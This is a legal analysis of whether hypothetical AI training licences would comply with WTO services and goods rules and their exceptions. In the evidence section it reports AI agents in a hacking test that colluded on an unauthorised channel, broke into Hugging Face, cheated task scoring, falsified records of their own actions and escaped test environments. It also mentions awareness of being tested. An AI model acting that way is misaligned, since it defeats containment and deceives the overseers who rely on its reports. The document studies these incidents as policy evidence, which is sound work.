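Most of Article VI applies only in sectors that a country has promised to open, where WTO members must administer their general laws in a "reasonable, objective and impartial manner". This duty mainly concerns how officials apply a law, not what the law requires. A regulator would breach it by demanding a full security audit from a Korean applicant while accepting a letter of assurance from a domestic one, even if the criteria were sensible. Officials must also decide a complete application within a reasonable time. A refused developer must have access to prompt and impartial review of the decision, even in sectors the country hasn't opened, unless that would conflict with the country's constitution or legal system.

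None of this helps a developer that gets a fair hearing but cannot afford the licence. Article VI:4 is more relevant to that problem because it instructs the Council for Trade in Services, on which every member sits, to develop rules that stop licensing requirements from becoming unnecessary barriers. Under these rules, the requirements should rest on objective and transparent criteria and be "not more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service", and licensing procedures should not in themselves restrict supply. But Article VI:4 only tells members to negotiate the rules, so a regulator cannot breach it.

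Article VI:5 of the GATS applies until the rules planned under Article VI:4 enter into force. A complainant has to prove that the licence undermines the country's promise to open the sector, that it fails one of the criteria in Article VI:4, and that nobody could reasonably have expected such a requirement when the country made the promise. No panel appears to have found a breach of Article VI:5.

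The first question is whether the requirement is more burdensome than necessary. Suppose Version C makes each developer build its own secure data centre, and the complainant shows that several developers could share one approved site with the same protection, cutting the cost of a licence from $400 million a year to $100 million. The revenue a company needs to break even would then fall from $2 billion to $500 million, and the fifth applicant would have $200 million left after paying for the licence. That would be good evidence that the requirement is more burdensome than necessary. If the complainant could not identify a cheaper way of getting the same protection, it could show only that the licence is expensive.

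The phrase "quality of the service" fits a safety law poorly. Customers judge an AI service by whether its answers are accurate and reliable, but a training licence mainly protects other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack by someone who stole the model. If quality covers only what the customer gets, many safety criteria would fail, because measures such as guarding a model against thieves have little to do with it. Berger and Chi (2025), in *Plurilateral Negotiations in the WTO on Services Domestic Regulation and Investment Facilitation*, read the purpose of VI:4 more broadly, as preventing measures that restrict trade more than their public policy objective requires. A panel would probably also prefer a broader reading, because under the narrow one a rule on how hotels dispose of their sewage would fail too.

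Another question is what trading partners could have expected, which for the United States means in 1994. Nobody then foresaw a licence for data processing above a certain number of operations. The defending government would describe its law more generally and argue that, because governments had licensed banks and nuclear plants for decades, others could expect them to license a new technology that turned out to be dangerous. But if it has already argued that its old promise can't cover large training runs because nobody foresaw them, it has helped the complainant prove that nobody foresaw the licence.

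The complainant probably can't rely on the usual presumption of harm either, because that presumption applies only once a breach is established, and under VI:5 harm is itself an element of the breach.

### The 2021 disciplines

In 2021 a group of members finished a set of rules of the kind that VI:4 had asked for. The WTO's *Reference Paper on Services Domestic Regulation* (2021) is a different text from the telecommunications paper of a similar name. In the sectors it has opened, a participating government that licenses a service must:

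- publish the requirements and procedures for getting a licence
- accept applications all year round, where practicable, and give a rough timetable
- decide complete applications within a reasonable time
- give reasons for a refusal, to the extent possible, and not bar an applicant from trying again merely because it failed before
- reach its decisions independently of any supplier of the service
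- use objective and transparent criteria, with impartial procedures that let applicants show whether they meet them.

Many of these rules are weak. *WTO Negotiations on Domestic Regulation* (Kampel and Anuradha, 2021) cites a WTO official's estimate that about two thirds of the provisions in a 2019 draft had qualifications such as "to the extent practicable". But the duties on independence and objective criteria have no such qualification in the final text.

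Fees must be reasonable and may not in themselves restrict supply, but this rule covers only what the authorities charge. It doesn't cover the money a developer would spend under Version C on a secure data centre and its own inspectors. It also leaves out auction payments, so it wouldn't stop a government from selling the five licences in Version B to the highest bidders.

A government might argue that the disciplines don't apply, because they cover permission "to supply a service" and its licence gives permission to train. The complainant would give the same answer as on coverage generally, that supplying a service includes producing it.

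The disciplines took effect in February 2024. Participants include the United States, the EU, China, Japan and the United Kingdom (WTO, 2024). *The WTO Disciplines on Services Domestic Regulation* (Bertola, 2025) gives the latest count as 72 members with 92.5% of world trade in services. India and South Africa are not among them. They were the only members to object when the others moved to write the disciplines into their schedules, and they withdrew their objections in early 2024. Participants must extend the benefits to suppliers from every WTO member. India could therefore invoke the disciplines against a slow American regulator, but the United States could invoke only Article VI against a slow Indian one.

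### Why they contain no general necessity test

Berger and Chi explain that the disciplines adopt VI:4's language on objective criteria and procedures but not its necessity test, which requires that a restriction be needed for its aim. That test is the part of VI:4 that matters most to the companies priced out by Version C. Without it, a regulator can comply with the disciplines while imposing a published, impartially applied requirement that costs $400 million when one costing $100 million would achieve the same aim.

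Members had agreed on a necessity test for licensing once, for accountancy. Under their 1998 disciplines for that profession, licensing measures may not be more trade-restrictive than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective. The listed objectives include protecting the public as well as the quality of the service, so an equivalent text for AI would avoid the argument about what "quality" means. The accountancy test is not formally in force, because members meant it to take effect with the results of wider services negotiations that never finished. In the meantime, they undertook only to avoid new measures that contradict it, as far as their existing legislation allows.

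Efforts to extend the necessity test to all services met opposition from rich and poor countries alike. Brazil, Canada and the United States submitted a paper against it. Diplomats from Kenya and the Philippines spoke against it at a United Nations meeting, according to *Developing countries voice opposition to 'necessity test' in GATS*, a page by Our World Is Not for Sale, a network that campaigned against the test. The chair's 2009 draft left it out. Tayob (2009), in *Necessity test for domestic regulation of services*, reports that Australia tried to restore a version that would have applied to the enforcement of technical standards and taken into account the risks of not meeting them. The European Communities replied that members had already rejected the idea and that reviving it would upset the balance of the draft. In 2017, with the full membership deadlocked, 59 members began negotiating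 among themselves, and the text they produced has no such test.

Many of the objectors wanted to protect their right to regulate and feared that trade panels would second-guess ordinary laws. According to Delimatsis (2010), arguably only a necessity test applied across all services could remove unnecessary barriers and arbitrary regulation. Version C supports this, since no other rule in the disciplines covers a requirement whose only fault is that it is too expensive. But experts may not know which safeguards such a new technology needs, so a panel's ruling would often depend on which side had to prove necessity.

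China accepted a stricter duty when it joined the WTO in 2001, promising that its licensing procedures and conditions in the sectors it opened would not be more trade-restrictive than necessary. Bertola lists six other countries, among them Ukraine and Viet Nam, that made similar promises on joining. If China adopted Version C, the United States could challenge its cost directly. If the United States adopted it, China would have to rely on VI:5 and prove that all of that rule's conditions were met.

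It's uncertain whether VI:5 still binds the 72 participants, because it applies only until rules developed under VI:4 enter into force, and the participants wrote that they were acting "pursuant to paragraph 4". A defending government could therefore argue that VI:5, including its necessity test, has expired in the sectors the government has opened. The complainant has the better argument, because the participants also agreed that the disciplines do not diminish members' existing obligations and acknowledged that further rules may follow under the same paragraph.

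### AI inside goods

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) contains a general necessity test, but the agreement covers goods. The test applies to technical regulations, which are mandatory rules on the characteristics of products or on related methods of making them. A training licence alone is not a technical regulation, because it controls a computation.

However, if the country also forbade the sale of cars and household robots whose built-in model came from an unlicensed run above the threshold, that ban would probably be a technical regulation, because it would set a condition on how part of the product was made. It is not always clear whether a ban is a technical regulation. The Appellate Body treated France's ban on products containing asbestos as one, but said that a ban on the raw fibres alone might not be.

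Under Article 2.2 of the agreement, a technical regulation may not be more trade-restrictive than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks if the objective is not met. The article names national security and human safety as legitimate objectives. A panel considers how much the rule contributes to its aim, how much it restricts trade, and how serious the consequences of failure would be. The WTO Appellate Body analysed these elements in a dispute over American origin labels on meat. In most cases the panel then compares the rule with an alternative proposed by the complainant, which must restrict trade less, achieve as much and be reasonably available.

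The obvious alternative for the car is to test the finished driving system. If the aim is to prevent crashes, a good test catches a bad system whoever trained it, so a training licence adds little. If the aim is to prevent dangerous training runs, testing the car comes too late, and the government can point to how much harm such a run might do. But the licensing rule then works only by making unlicensed training less profitable, and car sales probably pay for very little frontier training. The government would need evidence that foreign developers care about losing that market.

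### What a refused developer's government could claim

Suppose the licensing country has opened the service, applies the 2021 disciplines and refuses a Japanese developer a licence. Japan's claim would be strongest if competitors took part in the decision. For example, the government might give the safety assessment to a private testing body whose board includes engineers from three licence holders. The body's decisions would count as the government's, and they would not be independent of suppliers. A footnote lets governments choose how to organise their regulators, so an industry levy or a few inspectors who used to work at AI companies wouldn't be enough. Nor would a tip from a rival, such as Amazon's reported warning about Anthropic's model, if the regulator checked it and decided for itself.

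Secret criteria would also give Japan a strong claim. GATS Article III requires members to publish general measures that affect trade in services, whether or not they have opened the sector. Under the disciplines, they must also publish the requirements for obtaining a licence. Governments may withhold confidential information if disclosing it would harm the public interest. A regulator could therefore keep the questions in a hacking test secret, since publishing them could help applicants cheat and help criminals. Hiding the fact that applicants must pass the test would be much harder to justify. If the classified American test of 2026 decided who could get a mandatory licence, the United States would have to publish at least the requirement to pass it or rely on the security exception.

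A law whose only test is whether the regulator is "satisfied" is more open to challenge than Version A, which has fixed criteria. Officials may decide how much weight to give each criterion, but there have to be criteria. Version D is open to the same challenge if nobody can say what evidence would end the pause, because applicants then cannot show that they comply.

A claim based on delay is weaker than it looks. An applicant at the back of the queue might wait four years, but a "reasonable" period has no fixed length, and the government would argue that the work is difficult. The period starts only once the application is complete under national law. Under another footnote, a regulator may announce in advance that silence after a set period means refusal. Japan's case would be much stronger if it could show that domestic applicants got their answers in four months, because the complaint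 would then be about partiality.

A developer that won any of these claims would get a proper decision, and perhaps a licence if the refusal had rested on a competitor's influence. Winning would not make a licence affordable for a developer that Version C prices out.

Foreign developers may have a better claim outside Article VI. If the country accepted a British licence as proof of safety, for example, it would have to give Japan a chance to show that Japanese licences are as good, and it could not use recognition to discriminate between countries.

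Costly criteria can also breach the promise of equal treatment without mentioning nationality, if they shift competition in favour of domestic companies. Japan would have to show more than that its developer is too small to pay, since small domestic companies face the same cost. It would have a case if the criteria were based on what the leading domestic companies already had, such as a data centre design that only they used. In the Argentine dispute, the Appellate Body held that a panel should judge equal treatment by the effect on competition, without weighing the regulatory purpose. If Japan proved that effect, the licensing government would have to defend its safety aim under the exceptions.

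## Whether AI safety is an aim that the exceptions accept

A government whose licence breaches one of these rules can still win the case under the general exceptions. It has to plead them and supply the evidence itself, because a panel may not build the defence for it. Rangel (2022), in *WTO General Exceptions*, counted 48 attempts to use the exceptions in GATS and the GATT, and only two succeeded. Rangel was writing for Public Citizen, which is critical of WTO rules, but the number is low even allowing for that.

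A panel first checks whether the law serves an aim on the treaty's list and has the required connection to that aim. For most aims, the law must be "necessary". If the law passes, the panel turns to the chapeau, the opening clause that forbids arbitrary discrimination and disguised protectionism. Article XIV of GATS, reproduced in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, closely resembles Article XX of the GATT, so panels use rulings on one to interpret the other.

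| Ground | Services (GATS) | Goods (GATT) | What a licensing government might claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public morals | Yes | Yes | It is wrong to gamble with human survival for profit |
| Public order | Yes, if the threat is serious enough | No | Preventing attacks on banks or power grids |
| Human, animal or plant life or health | Yes | Yes | Preventing engineered diseases |
| Compliance with other laws that respect the treaty | Yes, including laws on fraud, privacy and safety | Yes, including laws on customs, patents and deception | Enforcing a ban on hacking |

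GATS also lists two grounds about taxes, and the GATT has several others, including the conservation of natural resources.

The GATS ground on compliance mentions safety, but it covers only measures that enforce some other law, and that law must itself be consistent with GATS. A government therefore can't justify Version B under this ground just by showing that it is a safety law. It could argue that licensing developers helps it enforce its computer crime statute, but it would have to show how.

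### Aims that panels have accepted

In the gambling case, the United States said its ban addressed money laundering, organised crime, fraud, underage gambling and compulsive gambling. According to the WTO report, the panel defined public morals as a community's "standards of right and wrong conduct", and public order as the preservation of a society's fundamental interests, as reflected in its policy and law. It relied on reports and testimony from Congress to find that the ban served both. The Appellate Body upheld that finding.

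A dispute over gas pipelines is closer to AI licensing. EU rules required pipeline operators under foreign control to get a certificate, which regulators had to refuse unless the applicant showed that it would not endanger the security of energy supply. Operators under EU control generally did not face this test. Russia complained, and the EU defended the rule on grounds of public order. The WTO panel accepted that energy security is a fundamental interest of society, partly because the EU's treaties and legislation already gave it so much weight. Japan suggested that energy security was only a means to other ends, but the panel thought this made no difference. By the same reasoning, AI safety could count as a fundamental interest even though people value it as a means of protecting their lives and institutions.

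Russia also objected that the EU had never clearly defined energy security. The panel required only enough clarity to judge the defence, not a definition in the legislation. A government defending a licence would still have to say which dangers it means, since "AI safety" can refer to anything from biased loan decisions to human extinction. Other laws that treat those dangers as serious would also help its case. The United States would be in an awkward position because its 2026 executive order expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing.

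The pipeline ruling is persuasive but not binding. IELP Blog's *Managing Risks as a GATT Exception under GATT Article XX(j)* (2024) describes the case as under indefinite appeal.

Animal welfare can qualify too. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that an EU ban on seal products addressed the public's moral concern about how hunters kill seals. It did not require the EU to state the exact moral standard. Bao (2026) notes in *Public Policy Defences in the Name of Security* that tribunals have also placed cuts in carbon dioxide emissions under the life and health ground. Climate change is a useful precedent for AI because much of the harm lies in the future and no single company causes it.

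### Whether safety is the real aim

The list is broad, but the law must pursue the aim that the government pleads. The United States failed this test in January 2026, when a panel ruled on the Inflation Reduction Act's extra tax credits for clean energy projects that used American steel and components. The United States said the credits protected public morals against Chinese misconduct. The panel accepted theft and forced labour as moral concerns but not "unfair competition" or "coercion", according to Galbraith and Wu (2026), in *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*. It then looked for a moral aim in the law's text, history and design, and found an aim of industrial competitiveness instead. Projects that used Chinese steel still got the basic credit, which did not suggest moral disapproval. The United States appealed in February 2026, as Kanth reported, so this ruling isn't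 binding either.

A complainant would read the record of the invented law in the same way. If ministers had promoted Version B as a way to build national champions, their speeches would be the best evidence against it. The complainant would also point out that customers in the licensing country can still buy access to models trained abroad without a licence. The government could answer that it fears dangers during and after a run on its own territory, such as the model being stolen or escaping from the developer's computers. That answer works only if the licensing criteria address those dangers.

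The licensing government's own conduct also matters. The tax credit panel noted that the United States pursues dominance in AI and other sectors through subsidies and executive orders, much as it accused China of doing. A government that exempted its own laboratories from the licence would have to explain why their training runs were safer.

How a panel describes the aim can also affect the defence. Bao contrasts two rulings. In a dispute over Brazilian tax breaks for makers of digital television equipment, the panel accepted the broad aim of bridging the digital divide, beyond the immediate aim of securing domestic supply. In a dispute over EU limits on palm oil fuel, another panel defined the aim narrowly, as limiting emissions from changes in land use linked to crop-based fuels, and did not count the wider fight against climate change when it assessed what was at stake. Bao finds the second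 panel's reasoning unconvincing and concludes that panels have some discretion in defining the aim.

A government could describe the aim of an AI licence broadly, as "preventing an AI catastrophe", or narrowly, as "making large training runs secure". The broad aim is extremely important, but it is hard to show how much a licence helps to achieve it. The narrow aim is easier to connect to the licence but sounds like a technical matter. A government would probably do best to describe specific catastrophes and explain how an insecure training run could lead to each one.

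### How much proof of danger a panel requires

Under the life and health ground, a government has to show that a risk exists. The leading case is the WTO's *European Communities* (2001), in which Canada challenged France's ban on asbestos. The Appellate Body held that a government does not have to quantify the risk and may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. France had little need for this flexibility, because asbestos had already killed many people and all four experts the panel consulted agreed that the cement products in question were dangerous.

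The EU banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained under a separate agreement on food safety. That agreement requires a government to base its measure on a risk assessment, which the general exceptions do not. In its 1998 ruling, the Appellate Body acknowledged that responsible governments often act cautiously when the harm could be irreversible, such as loss of life, but held that precaution does not replace the risk assessment. It also held that a government cannot justify a measure by theoretical uncertainty alone, since science can never prove a substance completely safe.

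One expert who supported the EU estimated that meat containing hormone residues might cause cancer in about one woman in a million. The Appellate Body did not consider this sufficient, because the expert had not specifically studied hormone residues in meat. The ruling would apply to AI only by analogy, but the same objection could be made to many predictions about AI that rest on a respected scientist's general worry rather than a study of the particular danger.

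A footnote in GATS allows the public order exception only where there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. The pipeline panel was the first to interpret these words. It took "genuine" to refer to how likely the threat is to materialise, and "sufficiently serious" to refer to how grave the consequences would be. The footnote does not say "imminent", a word that the GATT uses about threats to a country's monetary reserves, so a government could argue that a danger some years away also counts.

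The EU could act before a foreign-controlled operator cut off its gas. According to Bao, the panel reasoned that a foreign government might have a motive to harm the EU's energy supply, that it might be able to make the operator cooperate, and that the operator might be able to do the damage even against its own commercial interests. The panel thought that each inference was reasonable and that all three circumstances could really occur together. Bao considers the panel unusually deferential and finds that WTO tribunals are more permissive when a security claim resembles traditional defence.

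A government that invokes the public morals exception may not have to prove any risk. In the seal case, the Appellate Body rejected Canada's argument that the EU had to show a risk to its public morals.

### Evidence available in 2026

The best evidence for a government defending its licensing scheme is the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through a test of hacking skills, intending to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been set tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for ways to cheat the scoring. Agents joined in even though they recognised that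 the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some also falsified parts of the records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

The timeline also supports the government's case. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the internal software store that later agents used to communicate. OpenAI paused some evaluations, replaced the store on 6 July and approved a restart the next day. Within a day of the restart, agents were exchanging messages through the new store. A regulator could argue that a leading developer knew about a containment problem and still failed to fix it.

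A complainant would find weaknesses in METR's evidence, most of which METR disclosed. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact what they published. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. METR also said that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when it made some drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. These problems affect the details more than the break-in itself, which OpenAI reported.

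The circumstances of the test give better grounds for doubt. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack and had switched off filters that METR thinks would probably have blocked many of their actions. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agents' actions seem to have been aimed at finding out how the test was scored, not at gaining power or causing harm. A sceptic can therefore call the episode a lapse in computer security and argue that the remedy is better isolation.

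The break-in also does not show that training runs above 10^26 operations are the source of the danger. OpenAI redacted some of the context about how it trained the research model, and the government would need that information because panels look for evidence about the particular activity that a law restricts. In the gambling case, the United States failed to show a link with organised crime because it gave no concrete evidence that remote gambling was especially vulnerable to it.

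Other incidents suggest that the break-in was not isolated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* cites METR as saying that Anthropic has reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR has also documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Disclosures like Anthropic's are useful evidence because companies have little reason to invent their own failures.

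For the largest risks, a government would have to rely on expert judgement. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The asbestos ruling allows a government to rely on a minority opinion with far less support than that. But most respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

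In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Both studies predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

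In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance of extinction by AI are guesses. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics, but extinction by AI has no past cases and no comparable theory. The EU's cancer estimate failed for a similar reason. However, the asbestos ruling does not require a number, so a government could instead explain how the harm would happen.

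### Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control

Cyberattacks fit the exceptions best. An attack on a hospital threatens life and health, and one on a payment system threatens public order. The Hugging Face case shows that AI agents can carry out a complex attack, and a more damaging one could clearly be serious. The government would probably satisfy both parts of the footnote, but it would still have to connect the danger to large training runs.

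A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would threaten life on an enormous scale, so the aim clearly fits the life and health ground. The difficulty is evidence, because the Hugging Face case concerned hacking and doesn't show that models pose a biological risk. A government would need test results showing how much help models above the threshold give to someone without expert training. It may not want to publish those results or show them to a panel, which is one reason it might prefer the security exception.

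Many ordinary harms also fit the exceptions' grounds but do little to support a training licence. Chander's *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* lists dangerous medical advice and racially discriminatory credit decisions among the reasons governments regulate AI. These harms arise when people use a system, often one far below the compute threshold, so they are better reasons for rules on use.

Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop them, is the most contested case. Incidents so far show that agents do break rules, which is evidence of likelihood, but the harm was limited. Forecasts of extinction concern the gravest possible harm, but its likelihood is disputed. The complainant could argue that the government has proved two different threats, each of which meets only half of the footnote's test.

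Following the pipeline ruling, the government could argue that AI agents already pursue goals their developers did not intend, can already break into other companies' systems, and have already escaped the controls meant to contain them, and infer that a more capable model could do all this with far worse results. There is evidence for the first three steps, but the last is a prediction. It is a bigger step than any in the pipeline case, because governments have long used companies for political ends, whereas no AI system has yet taken lasting control of anything important. A panel that followed the pipeline ruling might accept the inference, but one that followed the hormones ruling would probably want research on how a more capable model could cause those worse results.

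A government could avoid much of this argument by invoking the public morals exception, on the ground that its citizens think it wrong for companies to put everyone's lives at even a small risk. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, by Shang and Du, finds no universal ethical standard for AI, but other countries need not agree, because the gambling panel accepted that moral standards vary between societies. The paper also notes that a state may impose sanctions to spare its own citizens from feeling complicit in another country's misuse of AI. A government might likewise object to dangerous training runs on its territory even if it could not prevent them elsewhere.

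After the tax credit ruling, that objection would have to be visible in the law from the start. Version D, which stops all large runs, would fit the objection quite well. Version B would be harder to defend on moral grounds because it lets five companies take the risk that it treats as wrong.

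## Whether the licence is necessary and fairly applied

Even if a panel accepts that the licence is meant to prevent disasters, the government must show that this particular law is necessary and applied without unfair exemptions. In the gambling case, the United States proved that its ban was necessary but lost because the ban appeared to exempt American horse racing.

### How the test works

The Appellate Body set out the modern necessity test in a dispute over beef. The WTO's *Korea* (2000) concerns a Korean rule that made small shops choose between selling imported beef and selling Korean beef. Korea said the rule stopped shopkeepers from passing off cheap imports as Hanwoo, the expensive native kind. In the gambling case, the Appellate Body applied the same test to services. A panel works through four questions:

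1. How important is the aim?
2. How much does the measure contribute to it?
3. How much does the measure restrict trade?
4. Could the government reasonably use an alternative that respects its trade promises, or breaches them less, and still reach the level of protection it has chosen?

The level of protection is the amount of risk that the government is willing to accept. An alternative to the licence that leaves more risk than that doesn't show that the licence is unnecessary, however little it restricts trade. The same is true of an alternative that the government couldn't carry out, or that would involve prohibitive costs or serious technical difficulties.

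The government has to present enough evidence on the first three questions to make its law look necessary. It doesn't have to list every alternative and refute each one, a task that the WTO report on gambling calls an "often impossible burden". The complainant then has to propose a specific alternative, and the government has to explain why that alternative is unsuitable.

Antigua lost on necessity because it didn't propose a usable alternative. The panel thought the United States should have "explored and exhausted" every option before banning online gambling, and faulted it for refusing to negotiate with Antigua. The Appellate Body reversed this because talks with an unknown outcome can't be compared with a law. It found no other suitable alternative on the record, so it held that the ban was necessary. China or Japan would therefore need to propose a detailed substitute for the cap at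 a hearing on Version B.

Other parts of the ruling would help a government that licenses training runs. The Appellate Body saw no reason why a promise to open a sector should affect whether a restriction in that sector is necessary. It also held that the United States did not need evidence about Antigua's own gambling industry, because the concern was with remote gambling wherever it came from. If a government's evidence showed that large training runs are dangerous whoever carries them out, a Japanese developer could not defeat a licensing requirement just by showing that it had a perfect safety record.

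### From beef to seals

Korea lost the beef case because it used ordinary policing against the same fraud at home. When some shops sold meat from domestic dairy cattle as Hanwoo, Korea relied on inspections and fines and did not require the two kinds of beef to be sold in separate shops. The Appellate Body took this as a sign that similar methods could work for imports. How a government treats a comparable danger is therefore evidence of what it could do about the danger in dispute.

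In the asbestos case, Canada proposed "controlled use", which would have let people handle asbestos products if they followed safety practices. France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease. The Appellate Body accepted that choice and found that controlled use would leave some people exposed, particularly builders and people doing their own home repairs.

Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres (used tyres given a new tread) because they wear out sooner than new ones and so add to waste. Dengue-carrying mosquitoes breed in water that collects in discarded tyres. In 2007 the Appellate Body asked whether the ban made a material contribution to reducing these risks. It let Brazil rely on reasoning and projections, because some policies, such as those against climate change, take years to show results. The European Communities suggested better ways of disposing of the tyres,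 but these would not have reduced the amount of waste, as the ban did.

In its 2014 ruling on seal products, the Appellate Body loosened the contribution test further, holding that a measure does not have to make a fixed minimum contribution to its objective. It also upheld the rejection of an alternative that would have admitted products from certified humane hunts, because inspectors would have struggled to monitor hunting on the ice and a reopened market might have led to more inhumane killing.

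France, the United States, Brazil and the EU all passed the necessity test with bans. A ban reduces the activity it forbids, so a panel needs little evidence that it contributes to its aim. Version B forbids some companies from training but permits others that may be no safer, so the government has to explain why it drew the line at five. Version D restricts more trade but may be easier to defend at this stage.

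### Three readings of "necessary"

*The Necessity Test and Trade in Services* describes the content of the necessity test as well established when a government uses it as an exception. The steps are well established, but lawyers still disagree about what decides a case.

On a strict reading, "necessary" is close to "indispensable". Panels under the old GATT system held that a measure was not necessary if the government could reasonably use one that broke the rules less. The Appellate Body later softened this a little, placing "necessary" on a scale from making a contribution to being indispensable, but much nearer to "indispensable". A strict reader would expect Version B to fail if any workable licence without a cap exists.

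On a balancing reading, the first three questions are weighed together, so a law with a more important aim may restrict trade more. A licence could therefore fail because it harmed trade too much for too little safety, even if no other law gave as much protection.

Regan (2007), in *The meaning of 'necessary' in GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV*, argues that the Appellate Body had never actually weighed a measure's benefits against its effect on trade. In its rulings on beef, asbestos, gambling and cigarettes, it recited the balancing test but also affirmed that governments choose their own level of protection. Regan thinks the two are logically inconsistent, because a government that may insist on zero risk may do so however much it restricts trade. He finds that the outcome in all four cases depended on whether an alternative reached the chosen level. The tyre and seal rulings came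 after the article, and neither ban failed because it restricted trade too much.

Regan seems right about the results, but the balancing language is still in the reports. *Making General Exceptions* criticises the Appellate Body for making general statements that were not needed to decide a case and then relying on them in later cases. A future panel might be tempted to rely on the balancing language in the same way if a law shut foreign companies out of an industry as valuable as AI.

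Regan says an alternative has to match only the level of protection the law achieves or the level the government claims to want, whichever is less protective. A government that claims to tolerate no risk but licenses five developers would therefore be judged by the risk those five create. On his reading, it must also seek the same protection from domestic and foreign sources of harm, and he thinks a failure to do so really troubled the judges in the beef case.

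### Whether a compute threshold measures danger

The invented law applies above 10^26 operations, so its contribution to safety depends partly on whether dangerous models need that many. A complainant could cite *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic could have trained those models without a licence under any of the four versions of the law.

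The disclosure doesn't mean that the largest models fall below the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, treats the figure as very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computation. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more computation. Those two models worried the American government in June. If Nesov is right, the threshold still catches some of the most dangerous systems but misses others that are nearly as capable.

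A fixed threshold also covers fewer dangerous models over time. If better methods let developers get the same result each year with a quarter of the computation (an invented rate), a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 next year and about 6 × 10^24 the year after. The law would soon exempt models as dangerous as the ones it was written for. A regulator could lower the threshold, but every reduction would bring in more companies and restrict more trade. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, the July version of the American FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold, also 10^26, but not lower it.

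Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. They first pretrain it on a huge body of text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks well. Kaplan's article responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well the raw model predicts text. Lower loss means better prediction. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports some of Kaplan's comparisons:

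| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Loss is not the same as computation, so these figures aren't direct evidence against a compute threshold, but they show how far a model can improve after the stage that a regulator measures. The law should at least count all the computation that goes into a model. According to its summary, the FRONTIER Act does this by adding the computation used for substantial later modifications to the total for the original run. Without such a rule, a developer could avoid the threshold by stopping at 9 × 10^25 operations and continuing the training in a separate run.

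Bigger models might even behave better. According to IT之家, Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for its small Haiku 5.5 model to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2, with two mid-sized models in between. Kaplan warned that the models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the comparison. A government could also argue that a rare failure by a very capable model may do much more damage than a common one by a weak model.

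A panel would probably still accept some link between computation and danger. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and regulators often use rough lines, such as a minimum driving age. The seal ruling doesn't require a law to cover every harmful product. The government would have more difficulty if the complainant proposed a better line.

One alternative to counting operations is a threshold based on what the model can do. Officials can't test a model that doesn't exist, which favours counting operations in advance. But they could require tests at intervals during a run and halt it if the model became dangerously good at hacking, for example. This would let harmless large runs continue and might also catch dangerous small ones. To justify counting operations instead, the government would have to show that the tests are unreliable or that the model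 could do harm between them. Its best evidence might be that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

### Whether training would move abroad

A complainant would also argue that the licence only changes where companies train. Version B refuses seven applicants, and if they all rent data centres elsewhere, there will be as many large runs worldwide as before. A model trained abroad can still help someone attack a hospital in the licensing country.

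How serious this is depends on which country adopts the law. A law in a small country with one large data centre would barely affect the number of large runs worldwide. The United States hosts most of the leading developers, and companies elsewhere learn from them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the average gap between American and Chinese models at about seven months by release date. It estimates the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow closely behind American ones, for example by training on American models' answers. If so, slowing the American leaders would slow Chinese companies too.

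This argument supports Version D more than Version B. Under the cap, the five strongest companies would probably keep their licences and continue at full speed, so foreign rivals would have just as much to learn from. ChinaTalk also focuses mainly on who would lead the race, but a country could keep its lead while the danger to its citizens grew.

The government has a better answer if its aim is to prevent theft or escape on its own territory, because moving a run abroad removes at least part of that danger from there. But it can then no longer justify the licence by citing every harm that a powerful model might do anywhere.

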